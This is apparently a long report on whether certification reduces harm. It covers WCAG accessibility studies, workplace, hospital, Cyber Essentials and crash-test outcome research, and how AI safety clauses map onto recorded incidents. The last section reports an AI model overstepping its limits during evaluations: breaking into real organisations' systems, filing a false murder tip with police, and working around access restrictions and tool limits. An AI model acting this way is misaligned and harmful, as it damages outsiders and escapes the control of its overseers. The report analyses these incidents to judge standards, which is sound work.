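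Colour contrast is a more worrying case, because the requirement is a precise number. Freire found that partially sighted users encountered 70 contrast problems that the guidelines covered. The page had passed the AA contrast criterion in 74% of these cases and the stricter AAA criterion in 44%. W3C calculated the AA threshold of 4.5 to 1 by multiplying a 3 to 1 minimum from an older ISO standard by 1.5, to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people with moderately reduced vision typically lose. The reasoning is sensible, but it does not replace testing whether partially sighted people can use pages with that contrast. A precise threshold in an AI standard could have the same weakness.

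The 74% figure does not show that the contrast criterion fails 74% of the time. A figure from Power and colleagues is easy to misread in the same way. They report that 16.7% of the covered problems occurred where the site had met the criterion (8.4 divided by 50.4). Their results section makes clear that this is a share of problems, although their abstract describes it as a share of websites and their discussion treats it as a share of criteria that sites had implemented.

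A failure rate needs a different denominator, which is all the places where a site met the criterion. A study that records only problems leaves out the places where nothing went wrong. If the users came across 10,000 links that met the criterion, the 41 confusing ones give a failure rate of 0.4%. If they came across only 100, the rate is 41%.

The coverage figure has a related bias, because developers had presumably already prevented some covered problems, which therefore never appeared in the sessions. Suppose that a site would have had 100 problems without the guidelines, and that the guidelines cover 70 of them. If its developers prevent 40 of those 70, users will run into the remaining 60 problems, of which 30 are covered. A study will then report coverage of 50%, even though the guidelines cover 70% of the original problems. The 50.4% is therefore a poor measure of how much the guidelines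 have achieved. It is better suited to estimating how much sites like these could still gain from full conformance.

Newer versions of the guidelines have probably raised the figure somewhat. WCAG 2.1 added two relevant criteria: one on the contrast of icons and controls, which addresses a gap Freire noticed, and one that helps screen readers announce status messages. The largest gap for blind users was the lack of a requirement that information be where users expect to find it, and neither 2.1 nor 2.2 added one.

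### Whether conformant sites cause fewer problems

Classifying users' problems can only predict the effect of full conformance. Comparing sites that conform with sites that do not is a more direct check. Power and colleagues made this comparison for WCAG 2.0 and found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems blind users had.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 16 home pages conformed at any level, one of them at AA and one at AAA. To have enough for a comparison, the researchers also counted as conformant three sites that had missed Level A by a single failure. The paper and the thesis name different sites as these three. With the paper's three, a recalculation from the thesis's averages for each site, leaving out one extreme outlier, gives 5.8 problems per blind user on a conformant site and 9.4 on the others. With the thesis's three,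 the averages are 6.6 and 8.7. Conformant sites therefore had between 24% and 39% fewer problems. A statistical test comparing seven sites with eight can easily miss a real effect of that size, so the study is not proof that conformance does nothing.

Counting the different criteria each site violated gave a clearer result than dividing the sites into conforming and non-conforming. The more criteria a site violated, the more problems blind users had on it, with a correlation of 0.54. The total number of violations had no significant correlation with problems. Freire suggests that a site with many kinds of violation gives users a mixture of barriers, which may be worse than one kind repeated. The number of violated criteria accounts for about 29% of the variation in problems between sites. With only 15 sites, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from just above zero to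 about 0.8. It may also not be causal, since careless developers may both violate more criteria and build more confusing sites. There was no significant correlation for partially sighted or dyslexic users.

Even so, a pass-or-fail certificate omits potentially useful information. In this sample, one site violated two criteria and another violated 35, counting all levels. A buyer who sees the list of violated criteria can tell such sites apart.

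Testing versions of the same website separates the effect of the guidelines from the site's general quality better than comparing different sites does. Freire describes an experiment by Leuthold and colleagues (2008) in which 39 blind people used three versions of a website: the original, one that conformed to WCAG 1.0, and a text-only version that followed the researchers' own nine guidelines. The WCAG version was not significantly better than the original in speed, errors or satisfaction. The text-only version was better for search tasks. The experiment covered only one website and an old version of WCAG, and it does not rule out a benefit on sites with worse barriers, such as a form that nobody can operate from the keyboard.

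Conformant sites are still rare. WebAIM, a US accessibility organisation, detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of the home pages in its 2026 survey, and automated tools can find only some kinds of failure. Because so few sites conform, it is still hard to compare conformant and non-conformant sites well, and enforcing the existing criteria could still do a lot of good. In the study by Power and colleagues, up to 42% of blind users' problems might have gone away if the sites had met criteria that W3C had already written.

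### Accessibility or usability

Many of the uncovered problems could affect any user. For blind users, the two largest uncovered categories were information missing from a page where they expected it and information appearing on a page where they did not expect it, which together made up 13.5% of all their problems. On a museum's site, for instance, users found the page about an object but not the room where it is displayed. No criterion covered slow pages or broken links either.

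W3C had argued in 2004 that such problems fall outside its task, because accessibility guidelines address barriers specific to people with disabilities, while usability affects everyone. Some limit is reasonable, since a checklist covering everything that can annoy a visitor would be long and hard to apply. W3C also explained that it judges proposed additions partly by how precisely somebody can test them. An expert can measure a contrast ratio from the page, but has to ask users to learn whether information is where they expect it. A standard that accepts only precisely testable requirements will therefore tend to leave out harms that experts can find only by asking users, however common those harms are.

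Power and colleagues reject the division. They argue that the purpose of web accessibility is to let disabled people use the web, so every problem that stops them matters. They add that WCAG 2.0 already contains usability requirements, such as helping users identify their errors. They also argue, based on an earlier study by Petrie and Kheir, that the problems blind and sighted people share affect blind people more severely.

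In that study, which Freire summarises, six blind and six sighted people did the same tasks on the websites of two mobile phone companies. On the first site, 17% of the problems affected both groups, and on the second, 11% did. Most of the rest affected only blind users. On the second site, blind users rated the shared problems as significantly more severe than sighted users did. A confusing menu delays a sighted visitor by a few seconds, but a blind visitor may have to listen to the whole page again. The study was small and gives no reason to think that every shared problem is worse for blind people, but it does show that a problem affecting both groups can be more severe for one of them.

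The dispute also affects the numbers less than one might expect. Accepting W3C's division and removing misplaced information, slow pages and broken links from the blind users' problems would take out 224 problems, none of which WCAG 2.0 covered. WCAG 2.0 would still have no criterion for about 40% of the remaining 1,159. Some of these may also be usability problems, but the gap does not depend only on the most obvious ones.

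Whether a problem counts as an accessibility problem can matter a great deal in a discrimination case or when W3C decides what to work on, but it matters much less to a blind customer who cannot find the right page. A certificate's designers can define its scope narrowly, as long as they say so and do not present the result as evidence that disabled people can use the site. A control group helps them decide which problems to count, because it shows which ones other users have too and how badly those problems affect them.

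### What the WCAG 3 draft changes

W3C's working draft of WCAG 3, dated 10 September 2026, replaces the present three levels of conformance with a single threshold. A site conforms if it meets all the "core requirements", which include text alternatives for images and captions for recorded speech. It can conform without meeting the "supplemental requirements", which go further.

The grades have moved from conformance to reporting. The draft describes five tiers, each of which includes the ones before it:

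| Tier | What a site has to meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Core requirements whose failure can cause physical harm or unreasonably increase risks such as financial or medical ones |
| 2. Foundational access | Also those whose failure can stop a disabled person from proceeding |
| 3. Conformance | All core requirements, including those whose failure merely hinders people |
| 4. Bronze | Also a number of supplemental requirements and of assertions about content |
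| 5. Silver | More of both |

The working group has not yet decided the numbers for Bronze and Silver, and it is also considering a scoring system with a Gold award. Under either plan, a site could show progress before it conforms and improvement afterwards, which it cannot do with a pass or fail result.

Ordering core requirements by the harm a failure can do is a reasonable response to a weakness in the current levels. For blind and dyslexic users, Freire found no significant correlation between the severity of a problem and the level of the criterion that addressed it. But the new labels reflect the worst harm a failure could do, and the actual harm depends on where the failure occurs. A missing description may be trivial on a decorative photograph but serious on a "pay" button. The labels will be more convincing if W3C checks them against the severity that disabled people report.

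The most direct answer to the problem of coverage is a new kind of statement called an "assertion". An organisation can declare that it followed a certain practice, such as training its staff or testing with disabled users. The assertion for captions reads, in part, "We have conducted usability testing with users who need captions". The organisation must also state that it made changes to fix or mitigate the problems it found.

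User testing can reveal problems that no criterion describes, so assertions could in principle cover harms that a checklist misses. As drafted, though, they are claims about a process. The organisation has to publish who makes the assertion, its date and when the testing took place. W3C only recommends that it keep an internal record of how many users took part, what disabilities they had and what problems they found, so an outsider could not tell a test with two people from a test with fifty. The assertion would be more useful if the organisation had to publish those details, along with the problems it left unrepaired.

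In this draft, a site does not need assertions to conform, and the working group has not decided whether they can ever be required. A site could therefore conform to WCAG 3 even if no disabled person had tried it. The draft still needs several years of work, so this may change.

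## Does certification reduce harm? Outcome studies from other industries

AI certificates are too new to have produced much evidence on whether certified products do less harm. Researchers have studied older certificates for workplaces, hospitals and cars by comparing injuries and deaths with and without certification. Their findings range from no detectable benefit to a 70% lower risk of death, partly because they made the comparison in different ways.

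### Selection and effect

Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and uncertified factories have 9. We can't tell from these figures alone whether certification made factories safer (an effect) or safer factories were more likely to seek certification (selection).

Figures from before certification help. Suppose that a few years earlier, when none of the factories had a certificate, the ones that later obtained it had 8 injuries per 1,000 workers and the others had 10. The future certificate holders were already 20% safer. Since then their rate has fallen by 25%, but the rate at the other factories has fallen by 10% without any certificate. Compared with the others, the certified factories have therefore improved by about 17%, since 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.83. The present gap of one third combines selection and effect:

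0.80 × 0.83 ≈ 0.67

Researchers call this kind of calculation "difference-in-differences" and often combine it with matching, which compares each certified factory with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and past safety. If researchers had only compared the certified factories before and after certification, they would have credited the certificate with the whole 25%, including the improvement that also happened at uncertified factories.

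The method assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without certificates. That assumption fails if a new safety manager both repairs the machines and applies for the certificate, or if factories apply after an unusually bad year, because the next year would probably have been better anyway. The opposite error is also possible, because a factory that repairs its machines to pass the audit may look safe before it receives the certificate. Researchers will then mistake an effect of certification for a tendency of safer factories to seek it.

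Random assignment avoids these problems. If a lottery decides which factories go through certification, the certified and uncertified groups will differ only by chance, even in ways nobody measured. Regulators can seldom refuse certification to half an industry, but they can randomise who goes first. When Denmark made accreditation compulsory for general practitioners, researchers compared practices allocated to 2016 with those allocated to 2018. Their trial protocol, *Accreditation in general practice in Denmark*, covers 1,252 practices.

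A buyer such as the bank only wants a vendor whose chatbot leaks less, so a certificate is useful even if it only identifies vendors that were already careful. A regulator who makes the certificate compulsory loses that benefit, because every vendor then has to hold one, and gains only any improvement that certification itself causes.

### Workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, the basis of today's ISO 45001, was a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but for workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with official injury data from individual US workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. They estimated, using matching and difference-in-differences, that certification then reduced injuries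 and illnesses by 20%.

In Denmark the same method of certification seems to have achieved much less. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than non-adopters' two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after, so the gap barely grew. The researchers also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

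Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. But two years is a long time to prepare, so selection probably explains much of the Danish gap. The American result may still hold for American workplaces if uncertified firms there do less of what the standard requires than uncertified Danish firms do.

Canadian provinces have a similar programme, the Certificate of Recognition. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones. Lost-time injuries, which keep people off work, fell 14% more in the certified firms. "Disabling" injuries, which in Alberta also include those that put a worker on modified duties, fell only 3% more. A firm can reduce lost-time injuries by preventing them or by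 giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. The difference between 14% and 3% suggests that certified firms made considerable use of light duties. In the American study, cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%, so the same explanation does not work there.

The newest study of the programme, Macpherson and McLeod's *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system...* (2026), compares 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others. Lost-time injuries fell 28% more in the certified firms, and "high-impact" injuries fell 20% more. Injuries without lost time changed by the same amount in both groups, which suggests that the certified firms did not merely move injured workers to light duties, since that should have increased injuries without lost time. But Macpherson and McLeod found no benefit outside construction, and they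 warn that unmeasured differences between firms that chose certification and those that did not may have affected the construction result. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) evaluated a newer programme in Ontario by following 1,680 firms for four years, and found some evidence of fewer lost-time injuries.

Process certification has also shown no clear benefit in the chemical industry, where accidents can be much worse. Li, an economist at Binghamton University, studied the industry's own safety programme, Responsible Care, from 1995 to 2010. The programme introduced third-party certification partway through that period. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents at participating plants, compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, serious chemical accidents are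 rare, so a study can easily miss a moderate effect.

An average can hide firms that do little more than obtain the certificate. The Danish study *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* found a small group of certified workplaces that put considerably less effort into safety than uncertified ones. Another small group had plenty of formal procedures, possibly for show, but few specific measures to prevent accidents. The audit score may help a buyer spot such firms. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019), injury rates in the Canadian programme differ between certified firms with low and high scores.

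### Random safety inspections

Safety inspectors tend to visit workplaces where they expect problems. Inspected workplaces can therefore have more injuries than others even if inspections work, and matching them with similar uninspected workplaces may not remove the difference. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which describes a plan for randomised research, warns that ordinary comparison-group studies of inspections can be highly inaccurate.

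California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a US House of Representatives committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

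This result is better evidence of an effect than the certification studies, because selection cannot explain it. But the inspectors came from a government agency that could impose fines, and they looked at the workplace itself. A private certifier who reads records every year may achieve less. A well-run management system could also achieve more than a single visit, so 9% is not an upper limit on the effect of certification.

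### Hospital accreditation

Hospital accreditation is a form of certification. Its standards mostly concern a hospital's organisation, equipment and procedures. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance for older people, US hospitals can pay a private accreditor or undergo review by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over.

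For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at unaccredited hospitals. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Readmissions after medical treatment were slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated their experience there slightly worse.

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. The difference in mortality for medical patients had a P value of 0.03, but they had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were testing several outcomes. Using a stricter threshold is good statistical practice, but missing it does not show that the difference is zero. If accreditation caused the difference, it would prevent four deaths per 1,000 medical admissions, a worthwhile benefit. Selection could equally be the cause,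 because the state-reviewed hospitals were more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effects of these differences.

The comparison also has no group without outside checks, because hospitals under state review can expect an unannounced inspection every year. The study therefore tests whether private accreditation is better than government inspection, and both could be useful even if the difference between them is small.

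Pellegrini (2019) replied in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. This is fair if the accreditor never claimed to reduce deaths from, say, pneumonia. But if researchers measure only what the standards require, they learn whether hospitals comply but not whether patients benefit.

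A randomised trial in South Africa found that hospitals can comply much better with an accreditor's standards without clearly improving on most measures of quality. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*, randomly assigned ten public hospitals to begin an accreditation programme and ten to wait about two years. Average compliance with the standards rose from 38% to 76% in the first group and from 37% to 38% in the second. A separate research team measured eight indicators of quality, including patient satisfaction, sanitation and the completeness of medical records, but only nurses' perceptions of quality clearly improved.

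The trial is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and several hospitals were not yet accredited when it ended. The researchers had also dropped deaths and complications from the indicators because they could not make them comparable across hospitals. In a commentary, the accreditor's chief executive and two colleagues blamed the lack of results on poorly timed and unreliable measurements. They had an interest in that conclusion, but the report's foreword also describes real problems with the measurements. The trial is still a good reason not to treat a rise in compliance as evidence of better care.

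Other hospital studies are more favourable. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths within 30 days from heart attack and stroke fell significantly after hospitals gained accreditation. The study compares the same hospitals before and after accreditation, which avoids the problem that accredited hospitals may have been better from the start. However, it cannot easily separate the effect of accreditation from general progress in treating heart attacks and strokes.

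Some of the benefit may also last only while assessors are on site. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that, across 1,984 hospitals, patients admitted during an accreditation visit were slightly less likely to die than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Hospitals do not choose the date of an unannounced visit, so selection is an unlikely explanation.

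### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations against five groups of technical controls, such as firewalls, malware protection and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a certification body reviews the organisation's self-assessment. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of the organisation's systems.

The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* cites insurance data as proof that the scheme works, and says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate.

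The difference is large enough to deserve attention, but certification may not have caused it, because the organisations that got certified may already have had better security. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, since an organisation that received a policy free with its certificate may forget about it or claim on another policy instead. To use the figure as proof, we would need to know how the insurer chose the uncertified organisations, how similar they were to the certified ones, and how many claims both groups made before the first group was certified.

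The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned an independent *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), for which consultants surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The evaluation did not try to estimate the effect of certification on successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. It relied on other measures, such as the share of users who were confident that the controls protected them (82%).

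Confidence was a poor measure because organisations that had never held the certificate reported similarly high levels. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certification, which would mean that certification changed little. According to the evaluation, these organisations may be more inclined towards security in the first place, or they may be overconfident about what they would have done.

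There is better evidence for the controls than for the certificate. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. That result applies when the controls are in place, and a self-assessment may be wrong about whether they are. The insurer could help settle this by comparing claims from holders of the basic certificate with claims from holders of Cyber Essentials Plus, after adjusting for size and industry.

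### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation, rates cars on how they perform in crashes. In its original side-impact test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. The institute measures how far the side of the car is pushed in and the forces on two dummies, then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The rating comes from an outside body and concerns how the product behaves, although it is not a certificate.

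*IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared the ratings with driver deaths on US roads from 2000 to 2009. The study included only models with standard side airbags, so the airbags alone could not explain the result. For every 100,000 drivers in a crash on the driver's side, 347 died in cars rated poor, 190 in cars rated marginal, 136 in cars rated acceptable and 92 in cars rated good. The study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and found that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars.

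This study also has a selection problem, because cautious drivers may choose cars with good ratings. Counting deaths per crash removes differences in how often people crash, but not in how severe their crashes are. Good-rated cars also had 57% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in frontal crashes. The test doesn't involve a frontal crash, so this is another warning sign of selection.

Teoh and Lund, who worked for the institute that runs the test, attribute this mostly to stronger passenger compartments, which help in many kinds of crash. That is plausible, but safer drivers or other safety features could produce the same pattern. Deaths of people on the struck side were 68% lower per registered vehicle. If drivers and other features caused the whole frontal difference and mattered equally in side crashes, the benefit specific to side crashes would be only about 26%, since 0.32 / 0.43 ≈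 0.74. The true figure is probably higher, because a stronger compartment should prevent some frontal deaths.

A later study, *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022), compared the test's underlying measurements with crashes from 2000 to 2016. According to Mueller, it found that better measurements were associated with a lower risk of death, and that the level of each measurement mattered in addition to whether a car reached a rating threshold. The measurements could therefore help a buyer compare two cars with the same rating.

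Some crash ratings make a smaller difference. In a newer IIHS test, only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examines how ratings from this test relate to driver deaths in frontal crashes. According to the IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure may be smaller partly because it includes frontal crashes quite unlike the test.

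### Whether measured performance tracks harm better

Sorted by the kind of requirement, the results seem to favour measured performance:

| Requirement | Study | Comparison | Difference in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Viswanathan and colleagues | Certified and similar uncertified US workplaces | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Process | Dyreborg and colleagues | Certified and uncertified Danish workplaces | Almost no further fall after certification |
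| Process | Macpherson and McLeod | Certified and similar uncertified Ontario firms | 28% greater fall in lost-time injuries, with no benefit outside construction |
| Mostly process | Lam and colleagues | Accredited and state-reviewed hospitals | 0.4 points lower medical mortality, possibly by chance |
| Mostly process | Salmon and colleagues | Hospitals randomly assigned to start or wait | Little or no change in seven of eight quality indicators |
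| Documented controls | DSIT | Survey of certified and uncertified organisations | Successful attacks not measured |
| Measured performance | Teoh and Lund | Good-rated and poor-rated cars | 70% lower driver death risk in crashes on the driver's side |
| Measured performance | Teoh and Monfort | Good-rated and poor-rated cars | 12% lower driver death risk in frontal crashes |

But the percentages are not comparable, because the crash studies compare the best group with the worst, while the workplace studies compare all certified firms with similar uncertified ones. If the side-crash rating were a pass-or-fail certificate and only good-rated cars passed, there would be 92 deaths per 100,000 crashes for cars that passed and 201 for all the others. That difference is 54%, compared with 73% between good-rated and poor-rated cars before any adjustment.

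The standards also differ in the range of harms they cover. Side impacts caused 27% of deaths among people in US passenger vehicles in 2009. If they caused the same share of deaths in a fleet of poor-rated cars, and replacing those cars with good-rated ones prevented 70% of side-impact deaths, total deaths would fall by about 19%, leaving aside any benefit in other crashes. Viswanathan and colleagues found a similar reduction, 20%, for a process standard that covers workplace injuries and illnesses in general. A narrow requirement can therefore prevent as large a share of total harm as a broad one if it has a larger effect on the harms it covers.

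These studies therefore can't establish that requirements on measured performance work better than requirements on processes. Differences within a single study are more informative, because they don't require comparing cars with hospitals. When Teoh and Lund analysed all parts of the side-crash rating together, only the rating of the car's structure had a statistically significant relation to driver deaths. The injury measurements from the dummies did not, although they seem closer to what happens to a person. A precise test can measure the wrong thing, as with the colour contrast criterion for websites. Its results can also fail to hold in use, as when diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

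The crash tests have an advantage that an AI standard could copy. The US records every fatal crash on public roads, and the cars involved can be identified by model. Researchers can therefore check each test measurement against deaths, and the institute can change the tests when they stop being useful. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) reports that 93% of vehicles had a good side rating by the 2012–2014 model years, yet side impacts still accounted for about a quarter of occupant deaths in 2012. The paper then examines serious injuries in good-rated cars, which is how to find what a test misses when nearly every car passes it.

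### Judging a claim that certified products are safer

1. Safer than what? The comparison may be with uncertified products, with products that passed another kind of inspection, or with the worst on the market.
2. Did anyone count harm? Compliance scores and customers' confidence can rise without any fall in injuries, leaks or deaths.
3. Was the certified group already safer? Look for figures from well before certification, preferably from before preparations for the audit began.
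4. How did the researchers choose the comparison group? Random assignment is best. Matching combined with before-and-after figures is useful, but a plain comparison cannot separate selection from effect.
5. Could the recorded harm fall while the real harm stays the same? A chatbot vendor might simply log fewer incidents, just as an employer can put injured workers on light duties.
6. How uncertain is the result? A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a worthwhile one.
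7. Does the result apply to this product? A benefit in large construction firms may not extend to small offices, and a result for last year's model of an AI system may not hold for its replacement.
8. Who supplied the data, and do they sell the certificate? If so, ask for the number of cases in each group and the method, as well as the percentage.

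## Checking AI safety requirements against recorded harms

The three-way sorting Freire applied to websites also works for AI, but it needs a list of harms. Freire got that list by watching people use the sites. Many AI harms are too rare to observe that way, or they fall on people who never used the system. Someone therefore has to assemble the list from records, and each kind of record omits different harms.

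### Where the records come from

Public databases are the easiest place to start. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly press articles, and groups those about the same event into a numbered incident. One incident, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a security test, has 16 reports. Another, in which several chatbots allegedly endorsed suicide to someone venting about their mental health, has one. The difference reflects what journalists chose to write about. Incidents also vary enormously in size. One covers at least 10,000 chatbots and another more than 100,000 exposed conversations. The number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many people each type of harm affects.

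Databases can also be out of date. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry with an AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July 2026. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anyone sorting incidents should check the original report where there is one.

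Developers' own reports contain details that journalists rarely get, such as a model's instructions and the record of what it did. But a developer's search for incidents can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed the fourth incident. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests overlooked a set that Anthropic noticed only in August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

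The second search is much more convincing than the first, but finding the four known incidents again is only a weak check on it. A scan with a one-half probability of catching each incident would catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Comparing companies by the incidents they report is also unfair, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will have more recorded incidents than one that does neither.

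Complaints can reveal harms that no developer looks for, but people complain only if they know that an AI system has affected them. On 18 July 2026, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. A bank customer may never find out that a chatbot revealed their details to a stranger.

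A user panel avoids some of these problems. Researchers recruit people who resemble the system's users and ask them to record what goes wrong over several weeks. Unlike the other sources, a panel also shows how often the system was used without trouble, so researchers can calculate a failure rate. But it will miss rare harms. If 500 customers each have 40 conversations with the bank's chatbot, a leak that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about twice, but one that occurs once in a million probably won't appear. A panel also leaves out people who don't use the system but may be harmed by it, such as the family of a murder victim.

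A panel therefore suits common problems, developers' records suit rare ones, and complaints and databases suit harms to outsiders. A list of risk categories helps to find harms that are still missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits of leading AI companies cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. If a collection of incidents has no entries in one of these categories, the most likely explanation is a gap in the sources.

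### Five incidents, sorted as an illustration

The following example sorts five incidents, four of them described above, by whether a clause would address such an event if the clause applied, regardless of when or where it happened. The incidents were chosen because they sort differently, so they cannot show what share of AI harms any standard covers. None of them involves deliberate misuse.

| Incident | Closest clause | Would meeting the clause have prevented it? | Group |
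|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | ISO/IEC 42001, impact assessment | Probably not | Not covered |
| Access to data behind a token or fee | AI Act, Article 15, cybersecurity | No | Not covered |
| Break-ins during security tests | ISO/IEC 27001, secure test environments | Yes | Covered but not met |
| Shared conversations in search engines | GDPR, Article 25, default settings | No | Covered and arguably met |
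| Chatbots endorsing suicide | California's companion chatbot law, prevention protocol | Uncertain | Covered, compliance unknown |

In all five cases, the company could have met the closest clause, so none of these failures came from an impossible requirement.

The first two incidents are part of a wider pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

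In the case of the false tip, Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune reports that Claude filled in the site's tip form, saying it might have information about one of the killings. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The harm was therefore small, but could have been larger if the spam filter had let the tip through.

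The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would not apply, because trying out tasks on random web pages is not one of the listed uses. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, has a related control on assessing how AI systems may affect people. The control does not specifically address a test that sends false information to outsiders, so the incident is not covered under Freire's strict rule. A more lenient coder might count the control as relevant, but Anthropic could have met it with an assessment that never considered police tip forms, and the incident would then count as "covered and met". The two coders would put the incident in different groups but agree that the clause offered little protection.

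Article 15 of the AI Act is the closest match for the restricted data. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, but in this case the AI system was getting around somebody else's protections. Laws against unauthorised computer access might also apply, but they often depend on what a person knew or intended, so a coder would need legal advice and a detailed account of the case. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

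In the break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security management, has a control that requires organisations to separate test environments from live ones and secure them. The control mainly protects an organisation's own live systems, but a test environment that is online when the testers believe it is offline is not secure on any reasonable reading. Better enforcement of this existing requirement would have been enough to prevent the break-ins, because disconnecting the environment would have stopped them whatever the model tried to do.

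The exposed conversations are harder to classify. People had created links to share their chats, and search engines then indexed the links. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires that personal data not be made accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A company can argue that creating a link is such an intervention. A regulator might reply that someone who sends a link to a friend has not chosen to publish the conversation. That interpretation would move the incident to "covered but not met".

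California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. This is mostly a process requirement, so an operator can have a protocol while its chatbot still produces a dangerous reply. Some of the chatbots in the incident may not count as companion chatbots under the law. The database entry rests on a single report. A coder would need to see the operators' protocols before choosing a group for the incident.

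For each incident that no requirement covers, the next step is to draft one and judge whether it would have prevented the incident. One candidate would require testers to state each task's targets, permitted actions and network limits. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions like these might have avoided some of the failures. It also points out that ambiguous tasks arise every day in real use. A second candidate would require tests to run without access to the live internet. Anthropic now applies this rule to all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. The rule would have stopped the false tip more reliably than better instructions. But it wouldn't suit a customer who needs an AI agent to fill in real forms, so a standard for agents in use would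 need a different safeguard, such as human confirmation before the agent submits anything.

### Benchmarks as requirements

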